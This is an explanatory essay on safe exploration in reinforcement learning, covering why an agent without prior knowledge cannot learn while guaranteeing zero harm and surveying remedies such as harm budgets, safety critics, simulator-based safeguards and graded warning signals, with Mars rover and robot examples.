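# Learning what is unsafe without first experiencing harm

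## Why learning a safety constraint seems circular

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without letting it do serious harm. The standard example is a rover on Mars. Radio signals take so long that nobody on Earth can steer the rover move by move, so it has to make some decisions alone, including which slopes it can climb. It could find out by driving at a slope, but if the slope is too steep, the rover may tip over or slide into a crater, and what it learns will come too late to help it.

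*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) simulated this case using elevation data from a 120-by-70-metre patch of Mars. The simulated rover was modelled on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees and travel 20 metres before it gets new instructions. The patch had a hill in one corner that the rover could not climb and a crater in another that it could not leave. A rover that moved at random explored for a while and then attempted an unsafe move. In an earlier simulation, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), a rover that explored without regard to safety promptly got stuck in a crater.

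Most research on learning by trial and error never had to deal with this problem. Saunders and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that it doesn't matter if a program dies millions of times while learning an Atari game. Nearly all of the theory assumes that the learner can recover from any mistake, according to *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026), and a learner that can always recover may as well try everything. But a self-driving car that has killed someone cannot make up for it by driving well afterwards. Harm that cannot be undone or made up for later is called a catastrophe.

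### States, rewards and costs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the results of its own actions. At each moment the world is in some state, such as the rover's position on the map. The agent takes an action, such as moving one square north. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that records how well things are going, such as the scientific value of the rock it has reached. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, sometimes partly by chance. The agent tries to find the policy that collects the most reward over time.

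To learn, an agent has to try actions whose results it does not yet know. The most basic method is epsilon-greedy exploration. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes it as taking the best action known so far most of the time and a random one otherwise. The random actions are chosen without regard to danger.

One could treat harm as negative reward, but then a big enough prize outweighs the penalty. Researchers therefore often keep a second number, the cost, which records harm or how close the agent is to it. The rule that says which states or actions are forbidden is the constraint, and one breach of it is a violation. A reinforcement learning problem with costs and a limit on them is a constrained Markov decision process ("Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action). Its objective is

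$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t)\Big]\le d .$$

Here π is the policy, s_t the state at time t, r the reward and c the cost. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. The symbol 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. The limit d is the expected cost allowed, and it is a harm budget when it is above zero.

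A stricter version applies the constraint at every step rather than on average. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) require a safety function g to satisfy g(s_t) ≥ h at all times, where h is a threshold. In their Mars experiment, the threshold corresponds to a slope of 29 degrees, and one sixth of the squares on the map are steeper than that. At the start, the rover has no information about where the rewards are or which squares are too steep.

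### Four claims that cannot all hold

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) brought together scattered work on such problems. It defined safe reinforcement learning as the search for high-reward policies where it matters that the system performs reasonably or respects safety constraints during learning, use, or both. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) included safe exploration among its five problems and described it as arguably the most studied of them.

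García and Fernández also point out in their survey that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. They conclude that in high-risk settings an agent cannot avoid such states completely without some outside knowledge. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) suspect that theorists have written so little about irreversible harm because it is unclear how an agent should learn about a new action without trying it.

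The circle comes from four claims, each of which sounds reasonable alone:

1. At the start, the agent does not know which actions are harmful.
2. It can learn about an action only by taking it.
3. It must never do harm.
4. It must come to act well, which takes actions that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

When the rover reaches an unfamiliar slope, it does not know whether the slope will tip it over, by (1), and it can find out only by climbing, by (2). By (4), it must sooner or later try ground like this, so it will climb without knowing. If the slope tips it over, it has violated (3). The rover might be lucky, but (3) has to hold whatever the ground turns out to be like. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) turns this reasoning into an impossibility proof.

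Any three of the four claims can be true together. If the rover has a complete slope map, (1) is false. If it has a tilt sensor whose reading rises as the ground steepens, it can learn about a steep slope from a gentle one, so (2) is false. If it is allowed to topple occasionally, as agents are in video games, (3) is false. If it stays parked on level ground, the first three claims are true, but it brings back no samples, so (4) is false.

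Every known way to avoid the circularity requires dropping or weakening at least one of the claims that create it, and relies on something the agent could not have obtained from its own trials.

| Remedy | Claim it gives up | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| A full list of what is forbidden | (1) | The whole constraint, in advance |
| Graded warning signals | (2) | A cost that rises before harm happens |
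| A safe seed, from which the agent expands | (1) in part, and (2) | Some states known to be safe, and a limit on how sharply danger changes between similar states |
| A fallback policy | (1) in part | One cautious way of behaving, known to be safe |
| A mentor or human overseer | (2) | A person who recognises danger beforehand and is on hand |
| Simulators, records, other people's accidents | (2) | Past or simulated harm that resembles the real task |
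| A harm budget | (3) | A number, and someone willing to accept it |
| Refusing everything unfamiliar | (4) | A safe way of doing nothing |

The oldest remedy is to list everything that can go wrong, and engineers still use it. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter programmed to override its own policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. They doubt that anyone could write a full list for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

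Their best-known illustration needs much less prior knowledge. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know only a tiny bit already to see that the book is safer. The example is persuasive because it requires so little, but an agent for which (1) and (2) hold strictly has no prior knowledge.

When a human helps the agent, which claim we give up depends on when the help comes. In the experiments of Saunders and colleagues, a human overseer steps in before the harm. The overseer needs no skill at the game, only the ability to see that a catastrophe is imminent and to supply an action that averts it. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent learns to call for a person once it is stuck. Since it begins without knowing which states are irreversible or how the world responds to its actions, it will inevitably enter some irreversible states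 while it explores. Relying on this kind of help means keeping (1) and (2) and giving up (3).

In the model that Liaw and Plaut study, an agent may abstain on any round and receive a reward of exactly zero. Abstaining, the last row of the table, looks like the safe choice for an agent in doubt, but it reveals nothing about what the other choice would have brought. An agent that abstains on every unfamiliar input therefore knows as little about those inputs after a thousand rounds as it did at the start, unless it gets information some other way.

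### Never, or within a budget

Definitions of safe exploration differ on how strict (3) is. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, ask for agents that respect safety constraints during initial learning as well as in normal operation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) sets the goal of minimising the harm that arises from learning. An agent that causes a little harm while learning can meet the second definition but not the first.

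The difference lies in d, the budget in the constrained objective above. A positive budget is clearly right for some costs, such as battery charge, which a robot can use as long as it finishes its mission before the battery runs flat. A positive budget becomes a problem when the cost represents a collision with a person. Because the limit applies to an average, a robot that incurs a cost of 25 on every run meets a budget of 25, and so does a robot that incurs no cost on ninety-nine runs and 2,500 on the hundredth.

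At d = 0 that problem disappears. Cost is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. A budget of zero is then equivalent to a rule of "never", and *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) sets up its problem this way.

Most earlier work sets a positive threshold, often 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing methods. Wagner and colleagues object that "positive thresholds conflate the problem specification with an algorithmic hyperparameter", a setting that an engineer adjusts until training goes well. A safety requirement should be based on what a collision does to people, but nobody chose 25 by asking how many collisions are acceptable. An engineer who tunes the threshold can trade safety for performance without deciding to.

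They also tested the effect of such a number by giving ten existing algorithms a budget of 15 instead of zero. On the easier tasks, such as keeping to a speed limit, the algorithms used up the budget and became markedly less safe, with no substantial gain in reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly declined. García and Fernández had made a related complaint about constrained criteria ten years earlier, that the right threshold is hard to choose and that the criterion does not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

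I find the argument about specification convincing for catastrophes, but the experiments reach less far than the argument.

Wagner and colleagues measured violations by the finished policy. They assume that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting, where violations hurt nobody, and they treat safe exploration as a separate problem. Their method aimed for zero violations, but on the four hardest tasks it completed between 66 and 79 per cent of runs without one.

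A budget also lets an agent explore. In an uncertain world, a strict limit of zero may leave the agent nothing to do but stand still, whereas an agent with a small budget and a known safe policy can use the budget to try an unknown policy. How much harm that permits depends on how long learning takes. Hao and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning usually needs millions of interactions even on fairly simple problems. Even a limit of one violation per 10,000 actions allows 500 violations over five million actions.

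Most theorems on safe exploration use a third standard, between a guarantee about averages and an absolute "never". Murali and colleagues regard guarantees about averages as too weak wherever a single violation can do damage. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their rover never enters an unsafe state at any step. In their experiments δ is 0.05, which allows up to a one in twenty chance that the rover enters an unsafe state at some point. This allowance covers the whole of learning, unlike a budget that renews with every run. The guarantee also depends on the theorem's assumptions being true of the ground the rover is driving on.

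### Model-free and prior-free

An agent is model-free if it learns values or policies directly from trials, without a model of how the environment behaves. It is prior-free if it has no information about safety except the results of its own actions. The circularity comes from being prior-free, which is the harsher condition.

A model-free agent cannot predict where an action will lead, but it can still get a great deal of information about danger from a teacher or an expert. García and Fernández classify most of the methods in their survey as model-free, and many of those use a teacher's advice or an initial policy copied from an expert.

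A model does not solve the problem for an agent that lacks knowledge of safety. An agent that has to build its model from its own experience must explore to do so, and García and Fernández observe that it then faces much the same exploration problem as a model-free agent. Even a model given in advance may contain no information about harm. In the simulations of Turchetta and colleagues, the rover knows from the start which square each move leads to, but not the squares' heights. One version of the rover used this model without any safety requirement. Because every square was reachable according to the model, the rover planned a path across the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

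Turchetta and colleagues say it is impossible to keep every visited state safe without any prior knowledge of what makes a state safe. According to Murali and colleagues, the problem arises at the first step. Before the agent has taken any measurements, it cannot certify any state as safe, so nothing would constrain its first action.

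## Why trial and error alone cannot avoid harm

A problem with one state and two actions is enough to prove that an agent cannot learn safely from its own trials alone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* calls this problem "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. An untried action could lead to either outcome, so the agent might miss high reward forever by avoiding it or get low reward forever by trying it.

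### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose an agent might be in either of two worlds. In World 1, action A leads to Heaven and action B leads to Hell. In World 2, the outcomes are swapped. The worlds look alike until the agent acts.

Whatever rule the agent uses to choose, even one that involves chance, it has only its observations to work from, and these are identical in both worlds. It therefore picks A with the same probability p in both. In World 1, picking B causes harm, so the probability of harm is 1 − p. In World 2, picking A causes harm, so the probability is p. The two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. An agent that always picks A is safe in World 1 but certain to end up in Hell in World 2, while one that flips a fair coin has a probability of harm of exactly a half in each.

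The agent could avoid both A and B if it had a third action, waiting, which is harmless and reveals nothing. It may wait a thousand rounds before trying anything else, or toss a coin each round to decide whether to act, but while it waits it sees the same things in both worlds. Let a be the probability that the first real action it ever takes is A, and b the probability that it is B. So a and b are also the same in both worlds.

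| What happens to the agent | World 1 (A good, B ruinous) | World 2 (B good, A ruinous) |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches Heaven | a | b |
| It falls into Hell | b | a |
| It waits forever | 1 − a − b | 1 − a − b |

The agent's chance of ruin in one world equals its chance of success in the other, so if a designer limits the risk of ruin to 5 per cent in both worlds, the agent will reach Heaven at most 5 per cent of the time in either. If the designer allows no risk at all, the agent must wait forever. The option to wait therefore only lets the designer choose between an agent that never learns and one that risks harm.

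The same reasoning applies after the agent has tried a hundred actions without harm. Everything it has seen is consistent with the next action being good and with it being ruinous. The earlier results are evidence about the next action only if the agent assumes that it resembles the earlier ones, and the agent cannot get that assumption from the trials.

This worst-case argument may seem contrived, since few people believe that an unfamiliar action is as likely to ruin them as to benefit them greatly. Someone who thinks that one new action in a million is ruinous may reasonably try a few. But that estimate is information about safety, which an agent without prior knowledge doesn't have. Acting on the estimate also means accepting a small risk of harm, so it doesn't guarantee zero harm.

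Some guarantees rely on a less obvious version of the common assumption that every mistake is recoverable. They compare the agent only with the best it could have done from its current state. An agent that has fallen into Hell, where all actions are equally bad, counts as a success by this measure because it can do no better. A guarantee of vanishing regret may therefore allow certain ruin, depending on how regret is defined.

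Liaw and Plaut describe the same problem when one action has unbounded positive reward and the other has unbounded negative reward. The agent can only guess, so their method depends on the agent being able to abstain. Researchers who build practical methods start from the same point. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed".

### What it costs to find out by trial

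An agent that can survive harm can learn from it, and it is possible to calculate how much harm this learning takes. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, studied an agent that chooses among slot machines. Each machine has its own fixed probability, μ, of doing damage on any pull, and a machine is safe if μ is zero. The agent knows none of these probabilities. It keeps pulling machines and drops each one for good the first time it does damage.

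The rule never drops a safe machine, because a safe machine never does damage. It eventually drops every unsafe one, provided that the agent keeps trying all the machines it has left. The question is how often it pulls unsafe machines in the meantime, a number that Castellano and colleagues call the exposure. An unsafe machine survives its first n − 1 pulls and does damage on the nth with probability μ(1 − μ)ⁿ⁻¹. The average of n under this law is 1/μ, so adding up the unsafe machines gives

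$$\mathbb{E}[\text{exposure}]\;\le\;\sum_{a\ \text{unsafe}}\frac{1}{\mu_a}.$$

For three unsafe machines with damage rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, it works out as follows.

| Damage rate | Expected pulls until dropped | Chance of surviving 100 pulls | Damage events in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | practically none | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.003% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 1 |
| Together | 112 | | 3 |

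The agent makes at most 112 unsafe pulls on average, nearly all of them on the machine that seldom does damage. The last column does not depend on the rates, because the agent drops each unsafe machine after it does damage once. An agent with fifty unsafe machines will therefore suffer fifty damage events. It could suffer fewer by abandoning machines that have not done damage, but it cannot tell which of those are safe, so it would abandon safe machines too.

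This is a good result if the damage is minor, like a blown fuse. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada pointed out in an earlier version of the work, *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020), that an agent looking for the most rewarding machine must keep pulling inferior machines without limit, whereas finding the unsafe ones takes a finite number of unsafe pulls. They also recognised that detecting unsafe machines requires unsafe actions. The 2021 paper states that unsafe events during training are "unavoidable" because the approach is model-free.

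Two complications increase the harm done while learning. If the agent tolerates machines that occasionally do damage, one damage event is not enough to reject a machine, so the agent must keep pulling a suspect one until the evidence is strong enough. The less willing it is to discard an acceptable machine by mistake, the more often it must pull the unacceptable ones. When actions have delayed consequences, as a rover's do, damage may occur several moves after its cause. Castellano and colleagues find that exposure grows with this delay.

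Trial and error works much worse when the harm is a catastrophe, because the agent doesn't get to apply its rule. If the three unsafe machines are mixed with seven safe ones and the agent chooses at random, the chance of damage in any round is 0.61 divided by ten, or about 6 per cent, so the first damage comes after about 16 rounds on average. If that damage is fatal, the agent has identified only one unsafe machine, usually the most obvious one, and can never use what it has learned.

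### What a clean record proves

The machine with a damage rate of 0.01 had a 37 per cent chance of causing no damage in a hundred pulls. An agent that had made a hundred pulls without harm might easily conclude that the machine was safe. Statisticians have a simple rule for estimating how high the risk could still be after such a run.

If an action does harm with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5 per cent is approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 300 harmless trials, an agent can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harm is below about 1 per cent. After 3,000, the limit falls to about 0.1 per cent, but no number of trials brings it down to zero.

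Even with an upper limit of 1 per cent on the chance of harm, an agent that takes the action a thousand more times could do harm ten times without contradicting its evidence. The limit also applies only to conditions like those of the trials, so a limit based on three hundred safe climbs on dry ground does not apply to climbs on ice.

Trials are also a poor way to certify dangerous actions because the trials themselves can cause harm. Suppose an engineer will accept an action only if it causes harm less than once in a thousand trials. Showing this takes about 3,000 clean trials. If the true rate is exactly one in a thousand, there is a 95 per cent chance that those trials will cause harm at least once. If the action is ten times safer than the engineer requires, the chance is still 26 per cent. For a limit of one in a million, the engineer needs about three million clean trials.

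### Learned estimates of danger

So far, the agent has had to try each action to learn how dangerous it is. A neural network can generalise, so a fall on one slope raises its estimate of the danger on similar slopes, and the robot need not fall on all of them. Many methods therefore train a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to later harm, and the agent consults it before acting.

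Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to overestimate the probability of catastrophic failure. The agent gets only a yes-or-no signal when such a failure occurs. It draws an action from its policy and takes it if the critic's estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to a hundred times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate, even though that estimate is above the threshold.

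Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including a robot arm that had to push an upright block without toppling it and a four-legged robot that had to walk without falling. Failures fell by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods, and the agent learned the tasks about as well or better. The failure rate dropped below the permitted level after about 500 episodes of 500 steps each, or 250,000 actions. Failures did not reach zero, and the researchers had said beforehand that they could not, because an agent whose only signal arrives on failure must fail a few times. Even when they set the permitted failure probability to zero, they saw "quite a few failures", which they attributed to the critic's errors early in training.

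They also proved a bound on the probability of failure after each update of the policy:

$$P(\text{failure})\;\le\;\chi+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here χ is the permitted probability of failure, ζ is the error from estimating failure rates on a limited sample, and Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates danger. The last term accounts for changes in the policy since the data were collected. In that term, φ limits how far one update can move the policy, γ is the discount factor, and ε_C is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy makes in any state.

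With ordinary settings such as γ = 0.99 and φ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_C. Because a probability is never above 1, the bound gives no information unless ε_C is tiny or the critic's overestimate is big enough to cancel the term. A further theorem limits the total number of failures over T steps to an amount proportional to √T. The failure rate therefore falls towards zero, but the limit on the total keeps growing, so four times as much training allows twice as many failures.

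Bharadhwaj and colleagues had to push their critic towards caution because an ordinary critic tends to underestimate cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues explain why in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025). An agent trying to reduce its cost picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, which may be lowest because the action is safe or because the estimate is wrong. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four, so on average it is 9, below the true cost of either action. Training then passes this error back to earlier states, and dangerous regions come to look safe.

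The MICE method keeps a memory of unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost when the agent enters a similar state. In eight simulated tasks, with ten million training steps and six random seeds per method, MICE broke the constraint much less than the comparison methods and earned similar or better rewards. Adding a fixed amount to every cost estimate worked less well. A constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so raising all cost estimates cannot replace identifying which states are dangerous.

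Gao and colleagues report that MICE maintained zero constraint violations throughout training in the tasks where a robot must keep to a speed limit, meaning that the average cost stayed within the usual budget of 25. They also ran one navigation task with the cost budget set to zero, and the policy complied. But MICE's memory is empty until the agent has entered unsafe states, so it can reduce repeated harm but cannot prevent the first. For self-driving cars, where collecting unsafe experience would be too expensive, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing datasets, so that the knowledge of harm comes from somewhere other than the agent's own trials.

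An agent that has become safe can also lose its knowledge of danger. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that most methods penalise dangerous actions only after the agent has experienced them. Once the agent stops violating the constraint, the penalties stop and the knowledge fades. The paper concludes that agents trained this way cannot reach a zero-violation policy even at the end of training.

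Agents that avoid danger from the start may not learn to recognize it. In an experiment in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), the comparison agents rarely entered a trap region during training, so they did not learn about it and often got caught in it afterward.

A more recent paper, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), isolates the role of outside information in training networks to identify the states from which a system can be kept safe. One group of networks learned only from an equation that any correct answer must satisfy. For a simulated landing rocket, more than half the states that such a network labelled safe led to a violation of the safety constraint. For the much simpler inverted pendulum, the network either labelled no state safe or got every "safe" label wrong. The equation has useless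 solutions as well as the right one, and nothing in the training ruled them out. With supervision added to the training, the share of wrong "safe" labels averaged under 1.2 per cent on all 15 systems. These are errors of prediction, not accidents during learning, but an agent that relied on the unsupervised networks' labels could enter unsafe states.

### Methods called "model-free" and "zero-violation"

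Some published methods appear to do what the proof rules out. The most direct challenge comes from Zhao, He and Liu, in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They put a safeguard between a learning agent and a simulated robot, which had to reach a goal, or push a box to it, while avoiding hazards and pillars. The safeguard checked each action the agent proposed and replaced any unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The robot committed no safety violations in any test, and it earned about 95 per cent of the reward of leading methods. Two standard algorithms for constrained learning kept violating the constraint even when their limit on violations was set to zero, which Zhao, He and Liu attribute to the algorithms' reliance on trial and error.

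Their own method relies on two other sources of information. The user specifies which states are safe, for instance by setting a minimum distance from every obstacle to prevent collisions. Before the robot moves, the safeguard can also use a simulator to predict where any proposed action would lead, so it can identify an action that would hit a pillar without the robot having to hit one.

"Model-free" in the title means that nobody has to write down the robot's equations of motion. The method still uses a simulator, which is a model of how the environment behaves, so it is not model-free as the term is used here, and it is far from prior-free. The simulator accounts for 98 per cent of the safeguard's computing time.

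Knowing which distances are permitted is not enough, because a robot can be at a permitted distance from an obstacle and still be moving too fast to stop. The safeguard therefore uses a measure of danger that also accounts for how quickly the robot is approaching, and the designers set its parameters from the robot's known limits on speed and braking. The proof that the robot always stays safe also assumes that only one obstacle is critical at a time and that the safeguard can react almost instantly. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) extended the guarantee to robots with a noticeable delay between decisions. The user still specifies the safe set, and the safeguard still queries a simulator.

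An agent that this safeguard keeps from ever making a mistake during training gets no unsafe experience, so it doesn't learn to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. If the safeguard is removed, the agent knows no more about safety than it did at the start. *Learn With Imagination* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem with S-3PO, a later method that uses the same safeguard. When the safeguard rejects an action, the simulator works out how much more dangerous that action would have been than its substitute, and the agent treats the difference as a cost. The agent therefore learns from violations that never took place, which Zhao, Sun and colleagues call "imaginary".

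With the safeguard on, S-3PO trained without any violations, and the trained policy's average cost was close to zero when tested without the safeguard. But the method relies on a simulator that is assumed to match the real system exactly, and the paper names the expense of obtaining one as the main limitation. The researchers hope to replace the simulator with a learned model, but somebody would have to collect the data for that model, and its errors would become errors in the safeguard.

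The word "zero" has a different meaning in methods that have no simulator. In *Triple-Q*, Wei, Liu and Ying describe their algorithm as model-free, simulator-free and free of constraint violation. It controls cumulative violation, the total over all of learning, so later caution can make up for earlier breaches.

A method may also start with a safe policy. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the initial phase of a zero-violation method uses only policies that the agent already knows to be safe.

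An agent can also acquire a safety policy by practising beforehand, but its safety then depends on how thorough the practice was. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) aims for no errors during exploration, using a safety policy trained in advance. Some errors remained, mainly because the policy had too little training in certain regions. In *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019), Heim, von Rohr and colleagues learn an estimate of safety by direct sampling, without a model of the system. They report that using the unfinished estimate during learning greatly reduces failures, but they can guarantee safety only once learning is over.

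### The exact claim

No prior-free method can guarantee zero harm and still learn.

A guarantee of avoiding harm must hold in every world that fits what the agent knows. If the agent has no prior knowledge, then for any action it has not tried, those worlds include one where the action is good and one where it is ruinous. To learn by trial and error, the agent must have some chance of taking the action in the world where it is good. Because the two worlds look the same until it takes the action, it has the same chance of taking it in the world where it is ruinous, so it cannot learn without risking ruin.

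An agent with no prior knowledge may still avoid harm by luck, and one that survives its mistakes may become safe after a limited number of them. The claim does not apply to agents that get information about safety from elsewhere, or whose designers assume something about the world that makes harmless trials informative.

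## What safe experience can reveal about danger

In the Heaven-or-Hell problem, an agent cannot tell the two worlds apart until it acts, and by then it may already have caused harm. If some harmless action gave a different reading in each world, the agent could take that action first and then choose correctly. So claim (2), that an agent can learn about an action only by taking it, is false wherever a safe action reveals something about a dangerous one. Whether any safe action does this depends on what the agent can measure and on how danger varies from one action to the next.

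### A distance instead of an alarm

Leike and colleagues built a small simulated test of whether a robot can learn to avoid harm without first experiencing it. The robot has to cross an island, drawn on a grid of at most ten by ten cells, to reach a goal. It moves one cell at a time and is not waterproof, so entering the water breaks it and ends the run. If breaking were its only signal of danger, it would have to enter the water to learn to avoid it. But the robot also receives the number of moves to the nearest water.

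With that number, the robot can map the shore without entering the water. One move changes the distance by at most one, so wherever the reading is 2 or more, any move is safe. Where the reading is 1, at least one of the four neighbouring cells is water, and the robot can go back the way it came. If it has already stood on three of those neighbours, it knows that the fourth is water. But a strip of land one cell wide has a reading of 1 all the way along, so a robot that always turns back at 1 would never cross it, even if the goal were at the other end.

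The number doesn't help an agent that ignores it. Leike and colleagues trained two well-known algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but they entered the water more than 100 times because neither had a way to handle such a constraint. Somebody has to build in the knowledge that zero means water and that the number changes by at most one per move.

Someone also has to choose what to measure. Heim and colleagues note that such a measurement, like the slope of the ground for a rover, usually only indicates what might cause failure, and that designers often set the limit on it more cautiously than necessary.

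A graded signal is better than a yes-or-no signal because the agent can extrapolate from it. Suppose a robot gets readings of 8, 6 and 4 at positions 0, 1 and 2, and knows that the readings follow a straight line and that danger begins at zero. It can predict that the reading will reach zero at position 4 and stop before it gets there. If it knew only that all three positions were safe, it couldn't tell whether the danger started at position 2.1 or at position 200.

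*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) gives an example in which numerical readings are noisy and yes-or-no labels are not. Even so, an agent learning from the readings is unsure only near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, while an agent learning from the labels is unsure about every state between those labelled safe and those labelled unsafe.

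People find yes-or-no judgements easier to give, so Bennett and colleagues designed an algorithm, SABRE, to learn from them without doing harm. In their example, a cleaning robot must not roll down the stairs. The robot keeps a list of all the safety rules that fit the labels so far, and takes an action only if every rule on the list allows it. It also heads for states where the rules disagree, and between runs it asks a person to label the actions available there. The robot can therefore stop at the top of the stairs and learn later that rolling forward would have been unsafe. Its knowledge of harm comes from the person, who labels actions the robot did not take. The safety guarantee also requires that the true rule is on the list at the start and that the robot has one policy that is always safe, such as not moving.

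An agent can also extrapolate from yes-or-no safety labels if the chance of a "safe" label changes smoothly with something the agent can measure. In *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) assume that this chance depends on a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. The agent estimates the weights from many labels, then predicts the labels of actions it has not tried. They point out that nobody could foresee danger if safety were completely random.

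### When a safe action teaches nothing

An agent may learn nothing about danger even from a graded signal. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies an agent that must choose an action satisfying a constraint in each of T rounds and gets a noisy reading of the constraint for the action it chose. The agent's regret is its total loss minus that of the best action that would have been safe in every round.

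In their example, an action is a list of numbers, like the settings of several dials, and an action a is safe if

$$\langle f, a\rangle \le 0 .$$

Here f is a list of weights that the agent does not know, and the angle brackets mean that each setting is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The only action the agent knows to be safe is to leave every dial at zero. The reading is then zero plus noise, whatever the weights are. The agent therefore learns nothing about f, however many times it repeats this action. At least half of the directions in which it could turn the dials are safe, but it cannot find out which, so it must leave the dials at zero forever.

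The agent is stuck because it cannot expand its safe set. Suppose the agent knows the constraint's exact value for every action in a set of safe actions. Sridharan and Yoo call the set non-expandable if, for each action outside it, some constraint that the agent still considers possible fits all those values and forbids the action.

Now suppose that the best action in such a set is worse than the best safe action outside it by an amount c* in every round. An agent that must be sure of its safety can never leave the set, so it loses at least c* each time:

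$$\text{Regret}_T \;\ge\; T\,c^{*}.$$

If c* is 0.1, the agent loses 1,000 over 10,000 rounds and 100,000 over a million, so the loss per round never falls. The agent could avoid this by giving up claim (3). Sridharan and Yoo show that if only the running total of the constraint values has to stay small relative to T, the agent can achieve low regret without this kind of safe set.

The result is very different if the agent can safely take small actions. Suppose the constraint is ⟨f, a⟩ ≤ b for some known positive number b, and every action of length up to b is safe. The agent can then move slightly in any direction and see how the reading changes.

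Suppose an agent sets a single dial, with b = 0.2 and a true weight of 0.5. At first it knows only that settings up to 0.2 are safe. When it tries 0.2, it observes that ⟨f, a⟩ is 0.1. It can then work out that the weight is 0.5, so settings up to 0.4 are safe and higher ones are not, without trying any setting above 0.2.

With noise, the agent has to average many readings. To get the weight it divides the average by 0.2, which makes any error in the average five times larger. In general the error grows in proportion to 1/b, so a smaller safe set means slower learning. For constraints and losses of this linear kind, Sridharan and Yoo prove that with probability at least 1 − 3δ the agent is safe in every round and

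$$\text{Regret}_T = O\!\left(\frac{d}{b}\,\sqrt{T}\,\log\frac{T}{d\delta}\right),$$

where d is the number of dials and O hides a constant factor. The square root of T is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If b is very close to zero, the bound becomes so large that it guarantees nothing, which is what one would expect from the first example.

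When the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions rather than adjustable settings, Sridharan and Yoo assume that for any two constraints it considers possible, at least one action it already knows to be safe would give clearly different readings under the two constraints. If two constraints would give the same readings for every known safe action, the agent can't tell them apart, even with many safe actions and a precise sensor.

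### Harm that is already certain

So far, each action has been either safe or harmful by itself. In a world that changes from one step to the next, an action can do no harm when the agent takes it but make later harm unavoidable. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour one metre from a brick wall. It has not crashed yet, but not even a Formula One driver could stop it from crashing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) describes a car that has not yet touched a pedestrian but will do so even if it brakes immediately.

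Distance alone is therefore a poor warning signal for a fast car, as it was for the robots avoiding pillars. A car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 48 metres to stop from 100 kilometres an hour, so it can still obey a rule to stay 10 metres from the wall when it is already too close to stop in time.

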